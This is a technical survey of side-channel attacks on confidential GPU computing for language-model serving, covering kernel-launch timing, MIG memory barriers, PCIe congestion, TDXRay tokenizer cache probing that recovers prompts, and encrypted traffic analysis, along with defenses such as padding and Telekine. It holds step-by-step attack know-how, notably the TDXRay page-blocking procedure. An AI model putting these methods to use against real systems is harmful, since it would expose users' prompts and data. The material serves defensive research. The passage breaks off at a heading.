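Under CUDA 11.8, an observer could estimate the length of a graph by counting doorbell writes. This no longer works under CUDA 13.0, where a graph of 2,000 kernels produces one doorbell write, the same as a graph of one kernel. The GPU then runs the sequence without further launches from the CPU, so the observer can no longer see the order of the kernels or how long each one took.

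The size of the commands still reveals some information about the graph's length, since it grew by slightly less than one byte per kernel under CUDA 13.0. If the encrypted commands keep these sizes, an observer might distinguish a graph of 200 kernels from one of 2,000, but not from one of 201. Nobody has checked this in confidential mode, and the H100 studies used CUDA 12.4 and 12.8, which fall between the two versions that Yan and colleagues compared.

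An observer who detected the start and end of a graph would still learn how long the GPU had been busy. Yin and Wang put 96,000 matrix multiplications into one graph on a B300, and it ran for 7.04 seconds with confidential mode on and 7.03 seconds with it off.

Language-model servers can't hide as much as this, because the CPU normally needs the new tokens at the end of each step before it can send them to users. Yin and Wang counted small copies in each vLLM step even with CUDA graphs on. Their usual setup also divided a step into several graphs, and the step ran slightly slower when they recorded it as a single graph. If the divisions fall at every layer, the number of submissions per step would still increase with the model's depth.

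### Telling images apart from completion times

No one sold a confidential GPU in 2020, but researchers had proposed designs for one. *Telekine* (Hunt, Jia and colleagues, 2020) examines what a hostile host could still learn if such a GPU encrypted everything. The attacker controls the operating system and hypervisor but can't read the data or look inside the GPU. The attacker can only note when each kernel finishes, since the GPU signals this to the CPU.

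The victim was ResNet50, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard photo dataset. The attacker ran its own images through the same network, recorded the kernel times, and trained a second classifier to predict an image's class from those times alone. The attack requires a copy of the network but none of the victim's images.

For single images, the attacker picked the right class 78% of the time with two classes, 55% with three and 42% with four. Guessing would give 50%, 33% and 25%. With 30 classes, the attacker was right only about 6% of the time, which is still 1.9 times the rate for guessing.

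Hunt and colleagues also tried batches of 32 images. Some fraction of each batch came from one target class and the rest from three others, and the attacker had to name the target class:

| Share of the batch in the target class | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 25% | 29.3% |
| 40% | 33.0% |
| 60% | 41.0% |
| 80% | 50.0% |
| 90% | 56.1% |
| 100% | 65.4% |

In the first row, the attack performs close to guessing, as expected, because with a 25% share the other three classes are each, on average, as common as the target. In the last row, all 32 images belong to one class, and the attack does clearly better than on a single image. A larger batch requires more arithmetic, which amplifies small timing differences, and it averages out unusual images.

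When the attacker knew only when the whole network started and finished running, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. A CUDA graph would leave a host with roughly this measurement.

Hunt and colleagues think the differences come from operations that take a different amount of time when a number is zero. A network whose weights were all zero leaked almost nothing. A network with random weights leaked even more than the trained one, so the signal evidently doesn't depend on what the network has learned about images.

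Their experiment has important limits:

- They used AMD GPUs and AMD's software. In preliminary tests on NVIDIA GPUs, this particular attack was "much less powerful". They give no figures for those tests.
- They recorded the completion times inside the GPU's software library because it was easier. A real host would have to time interrupts or changes in memory, which would add noise.
- The GPU had no confidential mode.

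The percentages therefore can't be carried over to an H100. The more lasting contribution is a list of ways a host could time kernels without decrypting anything. Completion interrupts reveal when a kernel ended, and so does a copy that has to wait for the kernel. If the GPU takes commands from its queue only as kernels finish, the queue fills up, and the host can estimate kernel times from how often the encrypted contents change. Hunt and colleagues built Telekine to close these channels by sending fixed-size messages on a fixed schedule.

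### Sensing launches from another part of the same GPU

A much newer attack does work on an H100, but it comes from another customer sharing the GPU. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature lets several customers share one card by dividing it into as many as seven partitions, each with its own arithmetic units, cache and memory. In *Behind Bars* (USENIX Security 2026), Gu, Levine and colleagues, a different team from the IBM one, found that a customer in one partition can detect kernel launches in another. The attacker needs no special privileges and cannot see the PCIe bus.

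The signal comes from *memory barriers*, instructions that make the GPU finish earlier reads and writes before it starts later ones. Launching a kernel triggers barriers, and on the H100 they also affect partitions other than the one that issued them. The attacker continually runs thousands of reads in parallel and times them. Barriers elsewhere on the card slow these reads by about 0.7%. Random variation partly hides such a small change in ordinary reads, but a special type of read has timing steady enough to reveal it.

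Copies and calls to free memory also trigger barriers, but they are much rarer than kernel launches. During one run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open language model, the team counted about 19,000 kernel launches, 905 copies and one call to free memory.

#### Identifying the language model

The team ran 20 language models from the Hugging Face model library with varying prompts and recorded 300 traces of each. Each trace lasted three seconds, with a sample every 0.2 milliseconds. A small neural network trained on these traces identified the model with an average F1 score of 94.28%. (F1 combines how often an identification is correct with how many of each model's traces the classifier finds.) The classifier can only recognize models it was trained on, so the attack would work better against a customer who uses a public model than against one who designed their own.

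#### Measuring the length of the answer

The traces also show the two phases of a request. While the model processes the prompt, kernels run longer and launches are sparse. While it generates the answer, each kernel does less work, so launches come more often and slow the attacker's reads more.

The length of the second phase reveals the number of tokens in the answer. For GPT-Neo 1.3B and answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the attack found the exact number 97.4% of the time. Generating 30 to 32 tokens took between 1.7 and 1.9 seconds, so each extra token added nearly 60 milliseconds, long enough for about 300 samples at the rate used to identify models. A faster model would leave less margin for error. The length of the first phase similarly reflects the length of the prompt, but for Llama 3.2 1B that phase was so short that the prompt's length was very difficult to estimate.

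#### Where the attack stops working

These length estimates assume that the victim handles one request at a time. With a larger batch, the attacker can see activity fall as each answer ends, but can't reliably match an answer to a request. The team argues that customers who rent only part of a GPU often run one request at a time. Activity from other tenants also hinders the attack, because the attacker can't tell whose barriers it is detecting.

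Confidential mode was off. NVIDIA had not released a driver that combines it with MIG, although its white paper lists the combination as an official configuration and describes cache attacks as mitigated. Encrypting PCIe traffic would not stop this attack, because the signal never leaves the GPU. But when a confidential VM has a whole H100 to itself, no other tenant shares the GPU, and the host can't run its own kernels there instead.

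The result still shows that the timing of kernel launches on an H100 is enough to identify many language models and count their tokens. A host with equally good timing measurements could probably do the same, but it is uncertain whether a host can get them from outside the GPU, especially when CUDA graphs have removed most of the individual launches.

### Reading a model from its turns on the GPU

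Programs that share an NVIDIA GPU without partitions normally take turns. Kim, Lim and colleagues found in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (USENIX Security 2026) that an attacker running an ordinary program on the same GPU as the victim can use the length of these turns to infer what the victim's program is doing.

A turn on the GPU lasts at most about 2 milliseconds. The attacker launches a kernel that only counts for 2.5 milliseconds, slightly too long for one turn, so the GPU interrupts it once to let the victim run. If the victim uses 0.5 milliseconds and switching adds 0.2, the attacker's kernel takes 3.2 milliseconds from start to finish. The attacker repeats this thousands of times to build a record of the victim's turns.

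Kim and colleagues used such records to identify which of 20 image classifiers a victim was training, with an average F1 score of 94.40% across three graphics cards. The score changed little when the victim trained on different images from those the attacker had used for practice. Other programs running in the background lowered the average to 73.74%, and to 50.16% in the worst case, when their number varied a lot.

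The three cards were an RTX 2080 Ti, an RTX 3080 and an RTX 4090, and the experiment did not test confidential mode. On a confidential H100, an attacker would have to run a program inside the customer's own VM to share the GPU with the victim. The attacker would also need another way to measure time, because the attack depends on CUDA's event timing functions, which NVIDIA lists as unsupported in confidential mode. The host gains nothing directly from this attack, but it matters more to a customer who lets several users share one confidential VM.

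### What confidential mode changes in a launch

Yang and colleagues compared launches on an H100 in a confidential VM and in an ordinary one, using Intel TDX and a range of standard GPU programs. On average, confidential mode changed the timing as follows:

| Measurement | What it covers | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Launch overhead | Time the CPU spends on a launch call | 1.42 times as long |
| Launch queuing | Wait between one launch and the next | 1.43 times as long |
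| Kernel queuing | Wait between a launch and the start of the kernel | 2.32 times as long |
| Execution | Time the kernel runs, without unified memory | 0.48% longer |

They ran the GPU in CC-DevTools mode, but the results for full confidential mode should be close.

Kernels run for practically the same time in either mode (last row), so an attacker with an H100 can measure how long a model's kernels take and expect similar times on a victim's confidential GPU. The other rows show the delays that confidential mode adds around each kernel. These make the attacker's work harder because they come from the CPU and the drivers and carry little information about the model.

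#### When a launch involves the hypervisor

The launch that Yang and colleagues recorded included calls to the hypervisor. Such a call hands control to the host, revealing exactly when the call happened. If every launch made such a call, the host could time launches without polling.

This probably happens only on the first launch of a kernel, or the first few. When Yang and colleagues launched one test kernel 100 times and then a second kernel 100 times, the first launch of each was much slower than the rest. The recorded launch also went through the kernel-mode driver, which Gu and colleagues found the CUDA driver rarely contacts between setup and cleanup. Yin and Wang provide some evidence from Blackwell, where launching kernels individually slowed a language-model server by the same amount with confidential mode on or off. The three results fit together if the recorded launch was a first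 launch. The host might then learn when a program first uses a kernel, but would get no signal from the thousands of later launches.

#### Unified memory shows what happens during a kernel

Most of the above does not apply to programs that use unified memory. Yang and colleagues found that these programs' kernels took 189 times as long on average in confidential mode, because the GPU repeatedly stopped to fetch encrypted pages from the VM. Those fetches cross PCIe while the kernel is running, so the host can observe some of the kernel's memory use. Hunt and colleagues disabled unified memory in their design for this reason. Language-model servers that copy their data explicitly don't have this problem.

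### What a host could time on an H100

Nobody has published a measurement of CUDA launches taken from the host of a confidential H100. The table gives the most likely answers from how the launch path works:

| What the host might time | Likely answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The program submits work | Yes, roughly | Commands have to cross the bus, even if encrypted |
| Work finishes and the program is waiting for it | Yes, roughly | The GPU has to send a marker or an interrupt |
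| The program uses a new kernel for the first time | Probably | The launch may call the hypervisor |
| One kernel runs, and the program waits for it | Probably | The start and end both leave a trace |
| One kernel runs in the middle of a long queue | Usually not | The program submitted it earlier, and it may have no marker of its own |
| One kernel runs inside a CUDA graph | No, unless it uses unified memory | The GPU moves to the next kernel without the CPU |

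The doorbell is the least certain part. Confidential mode blocks access to most of the GPU's registers, but the VM must still notify the GPU of new work, so the doorbell presumably still accepts writes. Gu and colleagues' scan of the H100's registers can't settle this because it tested which registers return a value, and Yan and colleagues found that the doorbell on the A40 always reads as zero. If the doorbell is still in use, a bus analyzer could recognize it as a small write to a fixed address. Host software might be able to catch each write by blocking the register's page, as it could with shared pages, but the customer might notice the slowdown.

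The bounce buffer offers a slower way to track the GPU's progress. The driver can reuse a slot for new commands only after the GPU has fetched the old ones, so the rate at which slots change would give some bound on that progress. This is a variant of the queue signal that Hunt and colleagues described. It would work only if the CUDA driver places its commands in the bounce buffer, which nobody has confirmed.

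A host needs more precise timing to measure individual kernels than whole steps. The kernels in the Llama example take 41 to 299 microseconds each, so a host that polls would need to check several times in that period to measure one. Whole steps take milliseconds. To generate one token, a B300 would need about 6 milliseconds to read all 16 GB of the model's weights at the measured speed. Processing a prompt would take at least 20 milliseconds for 2,000 tokens and 41 milliseconds for 4,000, before counting attention. A host that checked once per millisecond could tell these steps apart, even if a CUDA graph hid the individual kernels.

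If a server has a single active request and processes the whole prompt in the first step, the host could estimate the prompt's length from the duration of that step and get the answer's length by counting the later steps. This is harder on a busy server. Servers often split long prompts into pieces and process them together with tokens for other users, so the duration of a step depends on the total work, not just one person's prompt.

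## What measured attacks on language-model serving show

Several research teams have used signals like those on the bounce-buffer path to infer the length of another user's language-model answer, whether the model refused to answer, which model was running and, in one case, the text of the prompt. None of the teams tested with GPU confidential mode on. Whether an attack would work in that mode depends on who the observer is and whether the signal survives when every transfer goes through an encrypted buffer.

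### Timing a neighbor's transfers from another GPU

In the cross-GPU attack by Song and colleagues, a co-tenant times reads of its own buffer in main memory while a neighbor uses a different GPU. The victims were language models that kept part of their weights in main memory, either because the models did not fit on the GPU or because the researchers configured them that way. Such a model moves data across PCIe the whole time it generates an answer.

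#### From a slowdown to the length of an answer

The attacker sends the victim nothing and works in four steps:

1. It times its own reads continuously and compares each reading with its recent average.
2. It treats a sustained slowdown as the start of an answer and the return to normal as the end.
3. It converts the duration into a number of tokens, using a relationship learned from one victim process with known answer lengths.
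4. It applies that relationship to a new victim process.

The attacker's estimates of answer length had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering from shortest to longest. Across five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the correlation ranged from 0.95 to 0.998.

These are best-case results. The researchers set the answer lengths, and when a model could stop on its own, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. The figures also leave out processes in which the attacker couldn't separate one request from the next. With the three larger models, this happened in three of nine fresh processes, either because the attacker's normal read time drifted or because the detector split single answers into fragments. Requests a second or less apart merged into one. The attack also needs the server's memory to be busy already, although the attacker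 can create that load if it is willing to spend the resources.

A high rank correlation can also make the attack seem more precise than it is. When the task was only to sort answers into short, medium and long, the method did no better on most models than a simple measure of how busy the victim was.

#### From length to refusals

Some models refuse in a sentence or two but answer acceptable questions at length. For those models, a short burst of activity suggests a refusal, and a refusal suggests that the user asked for something the model treats as forbidden. Song and colleagues measured this with balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on refusals and on normal answers, where guessing gives 0.5:

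| Victim model | Result |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.955 on 44 prompts |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 and 0.82 in two processes; a third failed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No better than guessing in one process; two others failed |
| Mistral-7B | No signal, because the model refused only 2 of 22 forbidden prompts |

The attack worked best on the smallest model. More surprisingly, it failed on Llama, even though Llama's refusals were 90 to 120 seconds shorter than its answers.

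A host that learned answer lengths by counting the token copies on a confidential GPU could infer refusals from those lengths in the same way, because the inference does not depend on main memory. The host would have the same trouble with a model like Mistral-7B.

#### Why the signal follows pages instead of bandwidth

The slowdown comes mostly from the IOMMU's address lookups, which compete with the attacker's reads. Writing to a new page can require a lookup, but sending more data to a page the IOMMU already knows does not. Song and colleagues summarize their measurements as

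added delay ≈ *k* × bandwidth × *f*(memory touched)

where *k* is a constant and *f* is close to zero for a small, reused region. At the smallest sizes, no bandwidth they tried produced a signal. At a fixed 4 GB per second, the delay grew with the size of the region up to about 24 MiB and then leveled off. Bandwidth matters once the region is large: with 128 MiB, each additional GB per second added 3.8 nanoseconds.

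The researchers inferred the lookups from timing. They could switch the IOMMU off on only one of their three machines, so the cause is less certain on the other two.

Only writes from the GPU to main memory produced the strong signal. Transfers to the GPU, whatever their size, changed the attacker's read times by at most 3 nanoseconds, so a co-tenant probably couldn't use this method to watch a model's weights load.

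#### A production server that did not leak

Song and colleagues also attacked an unmodified vLLM server with LMCache, software that saves the KV cache in main memory for later use. They tried four setups, including one with 48 simultaneous requests and traffic peaking at 8.47 GB per second. The attacker could not tell an active server from an idle one in any of them, scoring between 0.495 and 0.497 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

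The likely reason is that LMCache writes in bursts of about 16 milliseconds with long gaps between them. In a synthetic test, the attacker scored 0.85 against a steady stream of 50 GB per second, but only 0.54 when the same stream came in short bursts. The bursts also lowered the average rate, so the test doesn't show whether the gaps or the lower average hid the traffic. In another series of tests, nothing leaked below an average of about 2 GB per second.

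Bursts would be less of an obstacle for the host of a confidential GPU. The host can observe the bounce buffer directly, and clear gaps between transfers would make the transfers easier to separate.

#### Defenses, and the likely effect of confidential mode

One defense is to make every workload touch the same amount of memory. Song and colleagues tested this by padding the victim's smaller transfers until they covered a larger region, against an attacker with a fixed method and one that retrained on padded traffic:

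| Padding | Fixed attacker (area under the curve) | Retrained attacker (balanced accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 64 MiB | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 256 MiB | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Both attackers did no better than guessing when the victim kept accessing 256 MiB of memory. The researchers did not measure how much this slows a real server.

The other defense is to place customers who don't trust each other on different memory controllers. A victim slowed the attacker's reads by 336 nanoseconds when they shared a controller and by 0.3 nanoseconds when they didn't. An operator can do this without changing the customer's software, but has less freedom in assigning machines. Song and colleagues also suggest larger memory pages, which would need fewer translations, but have not tested them.

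Confidential mode may block much of this attack by accident. In a test outside confidential mode, where the victim's transfers went through an ordinary bounce buffer, the attacker scored 0.41, which is no usable signal. If NVIDIA's confidential driver keeps reusing a few of its half-megabyte buffers, the buffer memory the victim uses stays well below the 24 MiB at which the signal is strongest.

Decryption on the CPU could restore some of the signal. Song and colleagues found that a CPU program could also slow the attacker's reads, by up to 210 nanoseconds, once the program's data no longer fit in the processor's cache. In confidential mode, the CPU decrypts each result into private memory, so decrypting a large result would touch many pages there. However, their program was designed to stress memory, and ordinary decryption might use memory too lightly for the attacker to notice.

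The attacker would also need an ordinary GPU in the same server, because the attack kernel has to read main memory directly and a GPU in confidential mode doesn't allow that.

### Watching pages move on a Grace Hopper chip

NVIDIA's GH200 connects a CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module with a fast link instead of PCIe. The GPU can read CPU memory directly, and hardware counters track which regions it reads most. After 256 reads, the GPU raises an interrupt, and the driver moves a 64 KB page into GPU memory. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) shows that a customer can use this mechanism to spy on another customer in a different partition of the same GPU.

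The attacker reads one of its own pages 256 times, then counts how many more reads it can make before the page moves. On an idle machine, the count is 20 to 30. The count is higher when the driver is busy with another customer's work, because both customers' requests wait in the same queue. The attacker repeats this on fresh pages thousands of times per second to build a record of the other customer's activity.

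A classifier given 48-second records identified which of 20 language models the neighbor was running, with an F1 score of 93.7%. Nazaraliyev and colleagues then trained a classifier on one cloud provider's machine and tested it on another provider's, which had different driver and CUDA versions. It still identified the right model 72% of the time, relying mainly on the burst of activity while the model loaded.

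They also estimated how many tokens a small model, Gemma 3 1B, had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens for the prompt and answer combined. But the experiment used only 20 prompts, one at a time, and the attacker recognized the end of an answer by the victim's program shutting down. A real server keeps its model loaded between requests, so the attacker would need another way to detect the end of an answer.

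The GPU's 256 counters also leak information because all partitions share them. A neighbor that reads enough CPU memory can push out the attacker's counter and delay its page. After researchers changed ten test programs to use ordinary system memory, an attacker could use these delays to identify the running program about 95% of the time.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue. It described the leak as coarse and pointed out that untrusted customers do not share the NVLink connection. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that the attack needs only a shared driver and shared counters, not a shared link. They propose giving each partition its own counters and isolating its driver work.

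The customers in these experiments ran in containers on one operating system. A confidential VM has its own copy of the driver and, in the setups described so far, a whole GPU, so a neighbor would share neither. The cross-provider test is more relevant to attacks by a host, because it suggests that an attacker can learn the pattern a model produces as it loads on one machine and recognize it on another.

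### Earlier attacks through PCIe congestion

Researchers used delays on the PCIe bus to spy on GPUs before language-model servers became common targets. In *Invisible Probe* (2021), Tan, Wan and colleagues exploited machines where several devices share a PCIe connection through a switch. The attacker keeps the shared connection busy and measures how long its own transfers take. According to the summary in *USBSnoop* (2025), an attacker could use a network card to spy on a GPU this way and infer neural network architectures, as well as a user's typing rhythm from the screen updates.

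Side, Yao and Zhang did similar work independently in *LockedDown*. They objected that a network card would seldom compete with a GPU, because GPUs nearly always have their own lanes to the CPU. Their attacker instead runs a program on the victim's GPU and repeatedly copies 32 KB blocks to it. When the victim's browser uses the GPU to draw a web page, the copies slow down in a pattern that depends on the page. These patterns identified websites with up to 95.2% accuracy, and up to 90.6% when the victim used the anonymous Tor browser.

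Encryption doesn't prevent congestion, because encrypted data takes up as much of the bus as plaintext. But the attack by Side and colleagues needs two customers on one GPU and a nearly full bus. They could fill the bus enough only with pinned memory, which used over 77% of the bandwidth, compared with about 30% for ordinary memory. Confidential mode removes most of the speed advantage of pinned memory, so a program inside a confidential VM would find it harder to create enough congestion. The older kind of attack remains possible in principle if a confidential GPU shares a switch with a device that someone else controls.

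### Reading prompts from the CPU's memory accesses

The most damaging result comes from a part of the server that GPU confidential mode doesn't protect. Before a prompt reaches the GPU, a tokenizer on the CPU looks up each piece of text in a table to find its token ID. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues showed in *TDXRay* (2026) that a malicious host can follow these lookups inside an Intel TDX confidential VM and reconstruct the prompt.

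#### Following one lookup

The host can't read the VM's private memory, but it still manages that memory. Intel lets it temporarily block a private page, for example to move a VM to another machine. The attack uses this feature as follows:

1. The host blocks the pages that hold the tokenizer's table.
2. The tokenizer looks up a piece of text and touches one of these pages. The processor stops the VM and tells the host which page it needed.
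3. The host unblocks the page, but blocks another page that the tokenizer always uses just after a lookup. It then lets the VM continue.
4. When the VM stops at that second page, the host checks which 64-byte lines of the first page are in the processor's cache.
5. The host matches these lines to entries in the table, which gives it the piece of text.

In step 4, the host tries to read the same line of physical memory inside a hardware transaction, a group of operations that the processor either completes or cancels together. The read never returns the VM's data, but the processor cancels the transaction if the VM has just used that line, so the host can detect the access.

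The table's contents are usually public, even for a private model, because companies tend to fine-tune open models without changing their vocabulary. The attacker still has to learn where the table sits in memory. For Llama 3.2, the 128,256 tokens were spread over 2,175 pages. Hornetz and colleagues located them by sending the server about 4,000 prompts and watching which pages it accessed. This took about six hours, but the result stays valid until the server program restarts.

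#### What the host recovered

The researchers tested the attack on 500 short questions and on 500 invented customer profiles, observing each prompt only once. They used another language model to pick the questions out of the raw trace, and scored each recovered question by the edits needed to correct it:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer text)

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
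|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered exactly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Profiles with full credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles with US Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

Tokenizing a question while under observation took 62 milliseconds on average for Llama and 346 for Gemma, so a user would hardly notice.

These tests ran the whole model on the CPU, using the llama.cpp inference library in a VM with one processor core. They did not include a GPU, a busy server or vLLM. Hornetz and colleagues argue that the attack would still work if the model ran on a GPU, because the tokenizer finishes on the CPU first. They state on the project's website that "GPU confidentiality offers no protection". Their argument is convincing, but more cores and simultaneous prompts could make the trace harder to read, and another tokenizer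 would need its own analysis.

Answers may leak in a similar way when the CPU looks up token IDs to turn them back into text. Hornetz and colleagues expect that the host could follow these lookups but did not test this. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) presents such an attack on models running on a local computer. The attack depends on library code that the operating system shares between the attacker's and victim's programs. A host and a confidential VM would not normally share this code, so the attack can't be applied to TDX unchanged.

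Intel excludes side channels of this kind from TDX's threat model. Hornetz and colleagues notified Intel and several AI companies in November 2025. They also tested one fix, a table whose memory accesses look the same for every lookup. It made lookups 52 to 369 times slower, but they still took microseconds per token, a small part of the time a model needs to answer.

### What encrypted network traffic reveals

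The server also has to send its answer to the user, normally over an encrypted connection. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) measured what a network observer can learn from packet size, direction and timing alone. They ran 100 sessions for each pairing of 60 prompts with ten open models, and trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic.

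The classifiers identified the model with 97.7% balanced accuracy. They also sorted prompts into six categories, such as summarization, code and mathematics. Using only the packets of the answer, they chose the right category for 67.4% of prompts not in the training data, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

#### Why packet sizes reveal text and token IDs do not

In *NETECHO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) recovered about 70% of the information in medical and legal conversations from the lengths and timings of encrypted messages, using a language model to guess plausible wording. The servers sent each new piece of text to the user in a separate message as soon as it was ready. Longer pieces make longer messages, and encryption preserves the difference in length.

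On the way from the GPU to the CPU, the same answer consists of token IDs. Suppose that a model answers "I cannot help" and that each word is one token:

| Token | Bytes of text on the network | Bytes of token ID on PCIe |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | 1 | 4 |
| " cannot" | 7 | 4 |
| " help" | 5 | 4 |

The network observer sees the pattern 1, 7, 5, plus a fixed overhead for each message, and can look for phrases that fit it. The PCIe observer sees 4, 4, 4, which fits every three-token answer.

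Timing remains, and Pouryousef and colleagues tested how much it reveals without the sizes:

| Information used | Correct model, of 10 | Correct prompt category, of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| All features tested | 95.7% | 67.4% |
| Packet timing only | 66.5% | 55.4% |
| Packet sizes only | 87.8% | 49.1% |
| Guessing | 10% | 16.7% |

The model column uses one session per prompt, which is why its first figure is lower than 97.7%. The category column uses only packets from the answers.

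The timing row is the best available hint of what the rhythm of token copies could reveal on a confidential GPU. But each user has a separate network connection, while a busy server returns the tokens of all active users over PCIe in one copy, which mixes their rhythms. An attacker on the bus does have the advantage that no network delay blurs the timing. The classifiers also had to choose among only ten known models.

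### Whether the host still needs the bounce buffer

The table compares the main attacks. In the last column, "no" means the researchers did not test the attack with GPU confidential mode on.

| Attack | Observer | Signal | Secret recovered | Best reported accuracy | Tested in confidential mode? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Co-tenant on another GPU | Delays in main memory | Answer length; refusals | Rank correlation 0.99; balanced accuracy 0.955 | No |
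| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Co-tenant on the same GPU | Delays in page migration | Model; number of tokens | F1 score 93.7%; average error 4.6 tokens | No |
| Side and colleagues | Another program on the same GPU | PCIe congestion | Website visited | 95.2% | No |
| Hornetz and colleagues | Malicious host | Memory accesses on the CPU | Prompt text | Average similarity 94.2% | No; CPU only, inside a TDX VM |
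| Pouryousef and colleagues | Anyone on the network path | Packet sizes and timing | Model; prompt category | 97.7%; 67.4% from answers only | No |

A host that can carry out the TDXRay attack has little reason to estimate a prompt's length from the bounce buffer, because it can run the public tokenizer on the recovered text and count the tokens exactly. It also carries the VM's network traffic, so it can record the packets that Pouryousef and colleagues analyzed. If the server streams its answers without padding, those packets reveal more about the wording than any token copy on PCIe, and each packet belongs to a single user. Bounce-buffer analysis therefore adds little about the content of individual requests on an Intel server with an ordinary tokenizer.

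Encrypted CPU–GPU transfers could still help an attacker learn about the model. A tokenizer's table reveals the vocabulary, which may point to a family of models. Models of different sizes often share a vocabulary, but the sizes of the copies made during loading could distinguish them. Network traffic could also identify a model, but only if the attacker has already recorded that model's traffic. Array sizes can describe an architecture nobody has seen before.

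The bounce buffer would also matter more if operators fixed the easier leaks. *OTRO* (2026) develops a tokenizer whose memory accesses don't depend on the text, and some companies already pad their network packets. An operator could also tokenize prompts on a separate, trusted machine and send only the IDs to the server. None of these measures changes the copies between the VM and the GPU, so a host would still learn lengths, counts and timing, which is much less than the text.

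Hornetz and colleagues' methods for reading the cache are specific to Intel processors, although other researchers have tracked memory accesses on AMD's confidential VMs. The host's view of the bounce buffer doesn't depend on either company's cache design. An observer with only a bus analyzer can't control the VM's pages and so can't use the TDXRay attack.

Reading the bounce buffer is also harder to detect than the TDXRay attack. TDXRay repeatedly stops the VM, and it made the server about ten times slower while searching for the table. Software inside the VM could notice the unusual number of page faults and cache misses, which a host that only reads shared memory does not cause.

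*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, lists KV-cache access and speculative decoding among the side channels that nobody has studied systematically in protected environments. Both can affect what crosses PCIe. A host that obtained a prompt's text through a tokenizer leak could use it to label the transfers that follow, and so learn what that kind of request looks like on the bus. It could then try to recognize similar requests on a server where the tokenizer no longer leaks.

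## Padding, fixed schedules and their cost

To hide the size and timing of encrypted transfers, a system has to send traffic that looks the same whatever the secret data is. Researchers call such traffic *data-oblivious*. Each visible feature needs its own defense:

| What the host observes | Defense | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a message | Pad short messages and split long ones | Extra bytes |
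| Time of a message | Send at a fixed rate | Real messages wait for the next slot |
| Whether the program is active | Send dummy commands and data | Traffic continues when the server is idle |
| Queue positions and message counts | Encrypt the headers | More work for each message |
| Time taken to answer a request | Make all answers equally slow, or add random delays | Fast requests slow down |

Padding or a fixed schedule alone is rarely enough. If a server pads every copy to 1 MB but copies only when a user sends a prompt, the host still learns when the prompt arrived. Defenses for encrypted network traffic have often failed for this reason. According to *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026), attackers used timing to break a defense based on padding, and size and direction to break one based on delays. BuFLO, which sends data at a fixed rate, can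 in theory remove the differences in traffic, but it more than doubles the bandwidth used.

### Repairing the driver's management traffic

Gu and colleagues recommend that NVIDIA encrypt the headers and positions of the GSP queues, as well as the exposed fields of the SEC2 channel. This would hide the sequence numbers and element counts, but a host that compares snapshots could still count the slots a message fills, because the ciphertext in those slots changes. To hide this too, NVIDIA would have to pad the messages to a common size. The extra traffic should be small, since the driver sends few of these messages once a program is running.

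SEC2's completion signals are harder to fix because SEC2 cannot encrypt. The copy engines already encrypt similar signals for unified memory, so NVIDIA might be able to use them to encrypt SEC2's signals too.

The duration of a small GSP transfer reveals whether it carries a full page. To hide this, Gu and colleagues suggest constant-time handling or random noise. With constant-time handling, the GSP would delay its reply to an 8-byte request until a 4,096-byte request would have finished. The slowdown seems acceptable, since even an extra 100 microseconds on each of the 4,394 transfers they logged would add less than half a second over the whole life of the VM.

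The customer's own copies and kernel launches are a bigger problem, because there are far more of them and users notice when they slow down.

### How Telekine hides launches and copies

Telekine, which Hunt and colleagues built after their image-classification attack, is the most complete published defense for this traffic. It runs the customer's program on a computer the customer trusts instead of on the cloud machine. A library on that computer intercepts the program's GPU calls and sends them, encrypted, to the cloud GPU through an untrusted relay on the cloud machine.

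Hunt and colleagues moved the program because protected CPUs don't prevent side channels, and rewriting a large program to be data-oblivious is difficult and often makes it much slower. A recent attack supports their choice. In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) recovered prompts and answers almost completely from an Intel TDX VM by watching which model weights the CPU used. Padding PCIe traffic would not have prevented this attack.

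Telekine's library reduces all the program's GPU calls to kernel launches and copies. It puts the launches and copies in separate streams because on an ordinary GPU a copy often waits for a kernel to finish, which reveals how long the kernel took.

- **The launch stream** sends a fixed number of launches at each interval, each padded to 320 bytes. If the program has too few, the library adds *no-ops*, launches that do nothing.
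- **The copy stream** sends and fetches a fixed amount of data at each interval. The library splits large copies, pads small ones and sends dummy data when there is nothing to copy. It schedules the two directions separately.

The program still needs its operations to happen in the right order. A kernel must not start before its input arrives, although the two streams never wait for each other in a way the host can see. Telekine solves this with *tagged buffers*, areas of GPU memory with room for a short label at the end. Suppose that a program sends an image to the GPU, runs a kernel on it and fetches the result:

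1. The library chooses a tagged buffer and a new tag for the image. In the launch stream, it places a small waiting kernel ahead of the program's kernel.
2. The encrypted image crosses in the next copy slots. The GPU decrypts it into the buffer and then writes the tag.
3. The waiting kernel checks the buffer repeatedly until the tag appears. It then moves the image into place, and the program's kernel starts. Nothing outside the GPU marks this moment.
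4. When the program's kernel finishes, another small kernel puts the result in a second tagged buffer and writes a second tag.
5. The library keeps fetching this second buffer in its regular copy slots. If the tag is wrong, the result isn't ready, and the library tries again in the next slot.

The host sees the same sequence of launches and copies whether the kernel takes 1 millisecond or 10. The host can delay messages, but the delays don't depend on the secret data, so they reveal nothing about it.

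#### What Telekine costs

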